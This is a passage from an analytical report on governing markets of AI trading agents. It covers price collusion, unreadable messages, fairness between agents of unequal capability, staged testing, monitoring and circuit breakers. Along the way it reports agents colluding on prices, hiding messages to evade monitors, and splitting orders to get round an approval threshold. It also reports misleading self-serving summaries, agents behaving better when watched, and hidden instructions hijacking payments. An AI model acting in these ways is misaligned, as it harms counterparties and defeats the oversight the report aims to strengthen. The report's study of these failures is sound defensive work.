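Neither measure prevents suppliers from colluding on the prices they advertise to buyers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. In the wholesale market, the operator could replace the public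 board with quotes that only the retailer requesting them can see. But this would make it harder for retailers to compare prices, and a supplier could still pose as a buyer to learn its rivals' prices.

Regulators already restrict pricing software that uses competitors' data. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage, whose software recommends rents, used confidential information from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use such data when setting a rent, and RealPage could train its models only on data at least 12 months old. The settlement would also limit how local the models' data can be (Justice Department, 2025). According to Mondaq, most antitrust lawyers used to regard old or aggregated data as safe, but enforcers have changed their views because of algorithmic pricing. A month's delay may therefore not be enough to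 make sharing prices lawful.

### Messages that people cannot read

Someone with permission to read agents' messages may still be unable to understand them. Agents can save time and computing power by writing in shorthand or not using text at all, and requiring readable messages means losing some of those savings.

So far, most agents that use shorthand do so because developers set them up to. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) asked models to invent compact symbolic languages for solving problems. The models then generated between a sixth and a third as many tokens (words or parts of words) as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, at the same accuracy. This count excludes the instructions that explain each language to the model. There is some evidence that shorthand can also arise without a request. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in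 Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models may invent new words when they have very little room to communicate.

Shorthand can also be unreliable. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a sending agent kept reusing the same codes for different objects, so the receiver's accuracy fell late in the run. If a code for 400 lettuces gradually came to mean 40, neither the retailer nor an auditor could easily tell which number the agents had agreed on.

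Other systems pass on the model's internal state instead of words. As a language model reads, it stores numerical results called a KV cache, and a second agent can load this cache instead of reading a message. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, reports that such methods are 2 to 24 times faster than text, although the studies measured speed in different ways. Most of these methods require both agents to run on the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a trained method that also works between different models. When the receiving agent hadn't seen the original material, this method beat text in 33 of 36 comparisons.

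The benefits are sometimes smaller than they appear. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the cache meant for one question with the cache from another. The cache's content was essential when the receiver needed a fact that only the sender had. One model answered every such question correctly with the right cache, but did no better than guessing among the four options with a cache that lacked the fact. The models they tested also answered almost every question correctly when the missing fact was put in the receiver's prompt as text. On ordinary maths and science questions, which the receiver could solve alone, using the wrong cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. Much of the benefit credited to shared "thoughts" on these ordinary questions must therefore come from something else.

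For the wholesale market, a rule requiring readable messages would cost very little. If a negotiation has 20 messages of 150 tokens each and shorthand would cut this by two-thirds, then at $10 per million tokens the shorthand would save two cents on an order worth hundreds of dollars. Retailers and suppliers that use different companies' models usually can't exchange internal states anyway. The rule would slow agents down more inside a single company whose agents share long documents all day, since internal-state methods save the most time on long texts. But that company controls all the agents and can test them together.

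Agents can hide messages in ordinary text, so requiring readable text doesn't guarantee that a reader will see everything they communicate. Reid and colleagues list this among the ways agents might evade monitoring. Detection research has not yet produced a method that a market operator could rely on. A replacement test like the one Cheng and colleagues used could show that a message affects the receiver unexpectedly, but it wouldn't reveal the message's meaning, and the operator would have to rerun both agents. For now, a more practical way to limit concealment is to have agents make offers on a fixed form with little or no free text.

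### Partial disclosure and its weaknesses

An operator can often reveal enough for a particular purpose without disclosing the whole record. The main methods are proving a single fact, giving an auditor sealed access, delaying release and providing readable summaries.

A buying agent could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that its budget covers an order without disclosing the budget. But the way the agent bargains may reveal it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes a health insurance customer whose agent makes large concessions, then smaller ones, and stops near the customer's $3,000 limit. A supplier that receives bids of $1.00, $1.25, $1.35 and $1.39 can likewise guess that the limit is about $1.40. The paper proposes adding randomness to the agent's concessions, which made an observer's guesses 43% to 50% less accurate. The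 agents still completed 90.4% of negotiations, but the observer could learn something from their behaviour even with the added randomness.

With sealed access, the operator encrypts the records so that rivals can't read them and only an independent auditor can. If the auditor opens them only after a complaint, two suppliers can collude for years because no retailer knows enough to complain. The auditor should therefore also open a random sample of records. A regulator could have similar powers. The RealPage settlement, for instance, would let the Justice Department inspect the company's records after giving notice.

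The auditor could also be an AI agent that advises traders. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that collects information from others and sells summaries that help them judge whether a price is fair. In one of the tests by Erdogan and colleagues, a mediator that knew both sides' exact values found nearly the best possible deals, although the same information tended to reduce gains when the agents negotiated directly. But such an agent holds everyone's secrets and may reveal them. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, single agents with access to everything shared an average of 36.8% of the facts they should have withheld, across the eight models. A mediator should therefore return only a proposed deal, with no explanation that might reveal either side's limit.

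Delayed release makes it harder for suppliers to enforce a cartel, but it also means retailers get the information later. A small grocer that learns in June that it overpaid for lettuce in May can't undo the purchase. The operator could privately warn a retailer when a quote is far above the recent average, without showing it any other trader's price. However, an agent that requests many quotes could still use the warnings to work out the average.

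Finally, the operator could let agents use compact messages if they attach a readable summary to each one. This would preserve some of the speed, but the summary may be wrong or misleading. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected because it could see the offer's terms, which a person reading only the summary would not see. An auditor could test summaries by giving some of them to a fresh copy of the receiving agent and checking whether it makes the same decision as the original. If it often decides differently, the summaries are leaving something out. Prices, quantities and delivery dates should still go on the binding offer form in plain figures.

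## Judging and improving fairness between unequal agents

Agents can all obey a market's rules and still leave some principals much worse off than others. Whether that is unfair depends on what fairness means. It can mean equal treatment, where the same rules apply to every agent. It can mean equal access, where every principal can get a capable agent. Or it can mean a fair outcome, where the principals share the gains from trade acceptably.

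These aims can conflict. Suppose the wholesale market applies the same rules to every buying agent, but a grocery chain's agent runs on a leading model and a small grocer's runs on a cheap one. The chain pays $1.35 for a lettuce and the grocer pays $1.60. The market treats both agents equally, but they don't have access to equally good models. The operator then gives the grocer the chain's model, and the grocer's price falls to $1.50. The grocer still pays more because it orders 40 lettuces instead of 4,000, which gives it little bargaining power. The operator could close the gap by capping the price of small orders, but then it would no longer be treating all deals alike. It isn't obvious that it should, since small orders cost more per lettuce to deliver.

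Equal access also requires more than giving everyone an agent. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether someone can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A grocery chain with fifty agents, for example, can ask every grower for a quote at once. The user's knowledge matters too, because a grocer who doesn't know what lettuce should cost can't give even an excellent agent a sensible price limit.

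### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which unequal agents traded under the same rules. In December 2025, 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, with no human involvement until the deals were done.

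The company ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods. They didn't know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

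The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Result | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
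| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. Having the stronger model was worth about 12% to 13% of the mean price to a buyer or a seller. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to whether items sold, what they sold for or what buyers paid. The agents did follow their instructions. One, for example, haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had asked it to. But participants could do little to make up for a weaker model by changing its instructions.

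They also showed no clear sign of noticing the disadvantage. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With a split of 17 to 11, the true share of such people who prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and a snowboard someone wants easily outweighs a few dollars. The average fairness rating could also hide complaints. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer, someone whose agent sold too cheaply and also overpaid would give ratings on both sides of 4 that cancel out in the average.

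The price results are firmer because Anthropic assigned the models at random. But it did not randomise which deals took place, and it notes that Opus may have found better opportunities instead of bargaining harder. This makes little difference to the principal, who gains either way. The setting is the larger limitation, because the participants were colleagues at one AI company, some of whom wanted to seem nice, and they were trading used goods with the company's money. Both models came from the same developer and are now a year old. The experiment shows that a gap in capability can cost people money under identical rules, but not how large the loss would be in a commercial market.

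### Whether the stronger model always wins

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern earlier, with older models bargaining over electronics, vehicles and houses. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, than in deals where DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. The paper describes the sellers' loss as lost profit, but the figures are for payments. The percentage loss in profit would be larger, since the sellers' costs stay the same. Houses dominate these averages, which come from only 39 negotiations per pairing, so they are weak evidence about cheap goods such as lettuce.

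The 9,840 negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) match the wholesale market more closely. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained over a quantity and a total payment with a seller who didn't know. The seller made an average profit of $931 when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and $680 when the two models swapped roles.

Between developers, capability was a poor guide to who gained. Liang and Xu paired the leading models of three companies in both roles, with these results:

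| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% |

Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer and badly as a seller, so a grower and a grocer could use the same model and get opposite results. Other studies also suggest that capability does not always lead to better bargaining. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its negotiating performance. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but often failed to use it to their advantage, and that the opening offers largely determined the final terms.

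The agents' patience, set in the prompt, mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gain would shrink with every round of delay. Across the pairings in the table, buyers took 80.6% of the gain when the buyer was patient and the seller was in a hurry, and 46.1% when it was the other way round. A small grocer could therefore try telling its agent to act as though it had plenty of time. This may work less well in practice, because the agents in the experiment knew each other's patience for certain, while a real supplier might not believe a grocer who claims to be in no hurry.

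The clearest disadvantage of weak models was that they agreed to deals that lost money, even though their instructions forbade it. In the main tests, at least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the weakest group, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all these losing deals. Most current models would probably avoid this mistake, but the cheapest agents may not run on them.

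### The advantage of answering first

Some agents win because they are fast. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, and businesses' agents answered questions and sent proposals. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. In the least lopsided case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

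These rates don't measure how much customers lost, because a customer loses nothing when their agent takes the first of several equally good offers. In a second, more worrying experiment, customers' total benefit fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them.

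In the wholesale market, a grower with the cheapest lettuce could lose the sale because its agent took ten seconds longer to reply. Growers would then have more reason to pay for speed than to lower their prices. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, but researchers don't assume that they do. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures what booking agents prefer, requires a model to overcome the effect before its preferences can be measured.

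### How wealth and capability reinforce each other

A better agent is worth more to a principal that trades more. Suppose a premium agent costs an extra $100 a week and saves 2% on every purchase, roughly what the weaker buyers lost in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The grocery chain spends $20,000 a week, so it saves $400, or $300 after paying for the better agent. A small grocer that spends $1,500 a week would save only $30, so it is better off keeping the cheaper agent. The premium agent breaks even at $100/0.02 = $5,000 of purchases a week.

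The chain can then spend its $300 on an even better agent, or on lower prices that draw customers away from the grocer. Sharp and colleagues describe a further loop, in which a large firm's private data makes its agents more capable, better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may negotiate so often that small differences accumulate much faster than between people.

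Falling prices have the opposite effect. If the premium agent cost $20 a week instead of $100, the break-even point would drop to $1,000 and the grocer would buy it too. A grocer that could never afford a purchasing department would then have something close to one, which could narrow its gap with the chain. Whether agents widen or narrow that gap depends on whether the best agents stay expensive and how much better they are than the cheap ones.

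### Unequal bargaining as ordinary competition

There is a good case for leaving these inequalities between agents alone. Large retailers already hire better buyers and lawyers than corner shops do, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies tolerate large disparities in access to human experts. A grocer that agrees to pay $1.60 presumably still expects to make a profit on the lettuce. If the operator cancelled every advantage of a better agent, nobody would pay to develop one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) considers it an open question whether this inequality is worse than existing kinds. It adds that agents could greatly reduce one existing kind, the power that online platforms hold over their users.

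The main reply is that AI agents can negotiate at a much larger scale than people. A skilled human buyer can negotiate with a few suppliers a day, but a company can run thousands of copies of a strong agent and use them against every weak agent in the market at once. Competition also works only if customers can tell a good product from a bad one. A grocer that sees only its own prices may never find out that its agent overpays by 12% on every order, so it has no reason to switch agents.

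This reply justifies some intervention, but not forcing equal results. An agent that accepts a loss against its instructions, or ignores a cheaper offer because it came second, has made a mistake that leaves its principal worse off without rewarding anyone for offering a better product. An operator has good reason to prevent such mistakes, but much less reason to interfere when two competent agents split a gain 60 to 40 and both principals know roughly how they did. Collusion is a separate case because sellers that fix prices harm buyers however good the buyers' agents are.

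### The price of fairness

Correcting an unequal result can reduce the total benefit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure this loss relative to the allocation with the highest total:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair allocation) / highest total

Suppose agents A and B share 100 units of computing. Each unit is worth 3 to A's principal and 1 to B's. Giving everything to A produces the highest total value, 300, but B gets nothing.

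Bertsimas and colleagues examine two standards of fairness. One is max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Suppose A and B share 100 units, and each unit gives a benefit of 3 to A or 1 to B. Max-min fairness then requires equal benefits, so A gets 25 units and B gets 75, which gives each a benefit of 75.

Proportional fairness is based on percentage changes instead. An allocation is proportionally fair if switching to any other would not produce total percentage gains greater than the total percentage losses. We find it by maximising the product of the two benefits, 3x(100 − x), which gives x = 50. Moving one more unit to A would raise A's benefit by 2%, from 150 to 153, and cut B's by 2%, from 50 to 49, so the changes cancel out.

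| Aim | Units for A and B | Benefit to A and B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100 and 0 | 300 and 0 | 300 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 50 and 50 | 150 and 50 | 200 | 33% |
| Equal benefit | 25 and 75 | 75 and 75 | 150 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the agents honestly report what a unit is worth to them. Under equal benefit, A could claim that a unit is worth only 1 and receive 50 units, for a true benefit of 150, twice what it would get by reporting honestly. Under the highest total, B could claim a value of 4 and receive all the units. Proportional fairness avoids this problem here because it splits the units 50 and 50 whatever values the agents report. That holds for a single resource whose units are all worth the same to a given agent, but not in general.

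How much fairness reduces the total benefit also depends on whether the principals can pay each other. If the benefits are in dollars, A could take all 100 units and pay B $150. Each would end up with $150, and the total would still be $300. Where payments are possible, it is often better to give the resource to whoever benefits most from it and share the proceeds.

Finally, a high value can reflect wealth rather than need. A unit may be worth 3 to A only because A's principal is rich enough to pay for it. An operator that maximises total value would then favour the rich, and the result would count as efficient.

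### Remedies and what they give up

The operator could publish a quality score for each agent. A grocer would then know that its agent was weak, but so would every supplier, and they could charge it more. A single score would also mislead, since a model like Qwen3-Max can be a strong buyer and a weak seller. A private report would be safer. For example, the operator could tell the grocer each month that it paid 12% more for lettuce than shops with similar orders. The report would be almost as useful as a public score, provided that the comparison covered enough shops to hide each one's prices. None of these experiments tested disclosure. The participants in Anthropic's experiment learned about the two models only after the survey, so the experiment can't show whether they would have demanded a better agent if they had known earlier.

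Guaranteeing everyone a useful agent, even if some people had better ones, would help principals who can't afford a good one. Sharp and colleagues discuss this idea as "universal basic agency". A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. A public agent could lock people in to a single provider and weaken competition. If thirty small grocers used the same free agent, they would share its flaws, and suppliers would soon learn how it bargains.

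None of these studies tested such a guarantee, but their results suggest two requirements. The first is a check, in ordinary code, that rejects any deal outside the principal's limits. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for weak models, though they deliberately left such safeguards out of their tests. The second is resistance to manipulation. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, businesses put false claims and hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. A minimum agent that meets both requirements would protect a grocer from the worst deals, but the grocer would still not get the same price as the chain.

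Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user gets the same amount of virtual currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The auctions are meant to pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose each retailer in the wholesale market gets 100 tokens a week to bid for early delivery slots. The grocer's agent bids 90 for a Friday slot and pays it. The chain's agent judges demand better and gets an equally good slot for 40. The grocer would rather have the chain's slot and its 60 leftover tokens, so the auction fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that more capable agents may bid more effectively, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent.

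Equal budgets reduce the total benefit somewhat, because the chain may need early slots for twelve shops but can bid no more than a retailer with one shop. If the operator gave it twelve budgets, other retailers would have a reason to register fake shops. The proposal is largely untested, though Tomašev and colleagues cite promising early studies in which agents bid with a self-contained currency. Bidding with tokens suits resources that the operator controls, such as delivery slots or places in a queue, but not the lettuce itself, because growers can't pay their workers in tokens.

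The simplest way to remove the advantage of speed is to batch the offers. The operator could collect suppliers' replies for ten minutes and release them to the buying agent together, in random order. The delay hardly matters for Thursday's delivery but could matter when a lorry breaks down at dawn, so urgent orders might need an exemption. Bansal and colleagues didn't test batching, but they tested how agents choose from a list of three identical businesses. The leading models chose each position about equally often, while one small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third business 57% to 67% of the time. Random order wouldn't remove that bias, but it would spread the benefit evenly among suppliers over many orders.

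Sealed offers, which the other bidders can't see, prevent a stronger agent from adjusting its price to a rival's, but they also remove the chance to correct a bad first offer. The loss can be small, as it was for some models in Erdogan and colleagues' one-bid auctions when agents didn't know each other's exact values. Restricting agents to numbers, with no persuasion, changes who gains but doesn't reliably make the split more equal. When Liang and Xu did this, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for two of Google's models shifted in the sellers' favour.

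The most restrictive remedy limits which agents may deal with each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions proposals to use credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar capability. A grocer with a basic agent would then lose access to growers with advanced ones, who may well be the large growers with the lowest costs. With fewer sellers competing for its orders, the grocer could pay more than it did when it dealt with stronger agents.

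Matching agents by capability might not even make the split equal. Liang and Xu came close to testing this with pairings of three leading models, all of which would belong in the top tier. The buyer's share still ranged from 43% to 79%. A narrower limit would do less damage. For example, the operator could let any two agents trade but require a person's approval before a basic agent accepts a price far above the recent average.

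## Testing a population of agents and stopping it when it fails

Even with good rules, an operator can't learn how a hundred agents will behave by testing each one alone, because what an agent does depends on what the others have done. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the problem with an invented retailer. One agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to limit the cash tied up in that stock. The first agent orders extra, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks every order as critical, the second requires human approval for anything above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents succeed at their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. A test of the stock agent alone would have missed this, because the agent had no reason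 to split orders until the other one required approval for large purchases.

Testing agents in pairs isn't enough either. A market with 100 agents has 4,950 pairs to test, and some failures develop only among three or more agents or over many rounds.

### From simulation to limited release

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real harm: simulation, an isolated sandbox, a small pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. They wrote this for a single organisation that controls every agent. In the wholesale market, nobody does, so the operator also needs a trial in which each company brings its own agent. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues suggest making such joint trials a condition of taking part. For the market, the sequence could look like this:

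| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Copies of the agents trade in a virtual market | Anything the virtual market leaves out |
| Closed trial | Agents use real software with counterparties the tester knows, but no goods change hands | Other companies' unfamiliar agents |
| Joint trial | Each company connects its own agent to a shared test market | Behaviour that appears only when real money is at stake |
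| Limited release | A few companies trade real goods under low spending limits | Failures that need a large population |

The simulated agents should have the same models, prompts and tools as the real ones. Reid and colleagues warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. The simulation should also be run many times, because a single run can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

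Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If 2% of simulated trading days end in a price spiral and the factor is 5, the operator should plan for spirals on 10% of real trading days. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement, and the method doesn't help with failures that never occurred in simulation, because their estimated rate stays at zero.

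It is more efficient to cause rare failures deliberately than to wait for them. In another invented example from the same work, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the purchasing, production and delivery agents all act on the mistake. A tester can insert this error, measure its total cost, and time how long a manager takes to trace it. Other faults worth inserting include delayed replies, contradictory data and a sub-agent that stops responding.

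*Agents of Chaos* (2026) provides a model for a more realistic trial. Researchers gave six OpenClaw agents persistent memory and unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and had them set up email accounts. They put the agents on two chat servers, where the agents dealt with their owners and, in some cases, with each other and other people. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions. A tester who allows this should save the instructions every day, because an agent may have changed them by the time it misbehaves.

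A joint trial can expose misunderstandings that no company would find alone. For example, one company's agent might take "delivery by Thursday" to mean that the lettuce leaves the grower on Thursday, while another's takes it to mean that the lettuce reaches the shop by then. Each agent would pass its own company's tests but fail when dealing with the other. Companies that don't want to show rivals how their agents work can run them on their own computers and connect them to the test market.

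Agents may also behave better when they appear to be watched. Reid and colleagues recommend checking for this by telling an agent in some runs that it is being tested and in others that nobody is monitoring it, while keeping everything else the same.

The limited release has a similar weakness, because companies usually supervise a pilot closely, which can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. The operator should therefore end the pilot with a period at the level of supervision it plans to keep.

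AI developers also release their models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research, then testing and monitoring them during internal use, and then adding further protections for outside users.

### How teams of agents fail

Much of the evidence comes originally from Cemri and colleagues (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recounts that they sorted 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 types of failure, in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. About a third of the failures were misalignment between agents, such as when an agent guessed at an unclear request instead of asking, or failed to pass on something another agent needed. A language model assigned the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. The agents in each framework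 were working together on one task, so the study provides little evidence about collusion or conflict.

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not eliminate these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their reason, that even capable individuals can fail badly in a flawed organisation. Later evidence partly supports them. Newer models have largely stopped accepting deals that lose money, and some are much harder to fool with hidden instructions, but teams of agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 still leaked private facts. The one-in-three share describes systems from 2025 and is a poor forecast for current ones, though failures between agents still occur.

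Some of the labels have also become less useful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An alarm that counted repeated steps would therefore often interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

Studying a few dozen failures from a trial should show an operator the main problems, but not the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs into 17 broad categories and 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the categories and 81% of the types, but finding 99% of the types took 2,000 runs. Even the full set of runs can't reveal types of failure that didn't occur in it.

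The operator first has to notice that a run has failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that AI judges given the same information can disagree about what went wrong.

Errors can also spread without agents sending each other messages. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues describe how, in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while four agents were organising an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list, and each agent wasted more than eight hours. These are old models, but the weakness was partly in the file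 system, which didn't show who had created the file or on what evidence. A shared stock list in the wholesale market should show where each entry came from.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Several models checking the same deal can miss the same breaches, just as a second judge can. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. These models are from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but a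 larger proportion of those errors will be shared.

The 60% figure does not mean that a second checker misses 60% of what the first one misses, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. To see what shared errors can do, suppose that three checkers each miss 10% of bad deals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same bad deal is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

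or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a polite explanation for an inflated price. Out of 1,000 bad deals, all three miss the 50 in the blind spot. Each checker also misses 50 of the other 950 at random, which is a rate of about 5.3%. The number of bad deals that all three miss is then

50 + 950 × 0.053³ ≈ 50.

| Checkers' errors | Bad deals missed by all three, per 1,000 | Bad deals missed by at least two, per 1,000 |
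|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 28 |
| Half of misses shared | 50 | 58 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 |

Each checker is as accurate as before, but fifty times as many bad deals get past all three. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would miss those 50 deals too. The last column shows what happens if the operator blocks a deal only when a majority objects. Blocking on a single objection catches more bad deals but also stops more good ones. If each checker independently objects to 5% of good deals, this rule blocks 14% of them.

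An operator can measure how much its checkers' errors overlap by giving them 1,000 deals known to be bad. If two checkers miss 100 each and 60 of those are the same deals, their errors overlap heavily, because independent errors would coincide on only about 10. Replacing one checker with a model from another company may help a little. A different kind of check, such as code that compares the price with last week's or a warehouse count of the crates, is more likely to catch the deals that both miss. The checkers should also answer before they see each other's answers, since language models tend to go along with a group.

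### What to monitor while agents trade

Some failures show up only in figures for the whole market. In the wholesale market, the operator could track:

- The share of suppliers that change a price in the same direction within the same minute
- The gap between average prices and those at a market elsewhere
- Reservations per completed sale, which rise when agents overbook
- Messages per completed deal, which rise when agents get stuck in loops
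- The share of trade that runs on a single company's models
- How long requests wait for human approval

A high share of agents running on one company's models indicates a risk that many will fail together, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. If 70% of the buying agents use the same model, one misleading message could affect most of them at once.

Each measure needs a threshold, and many sensitive thresholds together produce frequent false alarms. If the operator checks 20 measures every hour for ten hours a day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect 20 × 10 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day. If it waits until a measure crosses its threshold in two consecutive hours, the chance per pair of checks falls to 0.01%, or roughly one false alarm every 50 days. This assumes that the hours are independent, but a frost that raises prices at nine will still be raising them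 at ten. Waiting also gives a real failure another hour to spread.

It therefore makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One unusual reading might justify only slowing the agents down, while several together might justify halting trading.

People have to interpret the alarms, and they get tired. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors among the cases reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers catch nine out of ten on a quiet day and four out of ten during the morning rush, the operator needs more reviewers or fewer alarms.

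An operator also has to decide what happens if nobody can tell whether an alarm is real. Under rules OpenAI announced for its own research in August 2026, a process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The same rule could stop the wholesale market twice a day if staff were slow to clear its false alarms. Monitoring also adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

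### Slowing, pausing and isolating agents

A rate limit is the mildest way to contain a failure. If each retailer can make only ten reservations an hour, a faulty agent can't reserve the whole lettuce crop before someone notices. The limit should apply to each retailer rather than each agent, because a retailer could otherwise get around it by running more agents. A low limit also restricts honest agents, especially on mornings when a shortage makes them search harder.

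A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measure crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too far too quickly. For agents that share a resource, Reid and colleagues propose first limiting the rate of requests, then slowing everything down, then pausing the whole system. In a lettuce market, the operator might slow trading if the average price rises 15% in an hour and pause it at 30%.

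They also recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't game them. Agents that expect a pause might also rush to buy before it starts, and so trigger it. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for fines, because a pause doesn't punish anyone. But the operator should still publish what happens to open orders during a pause.

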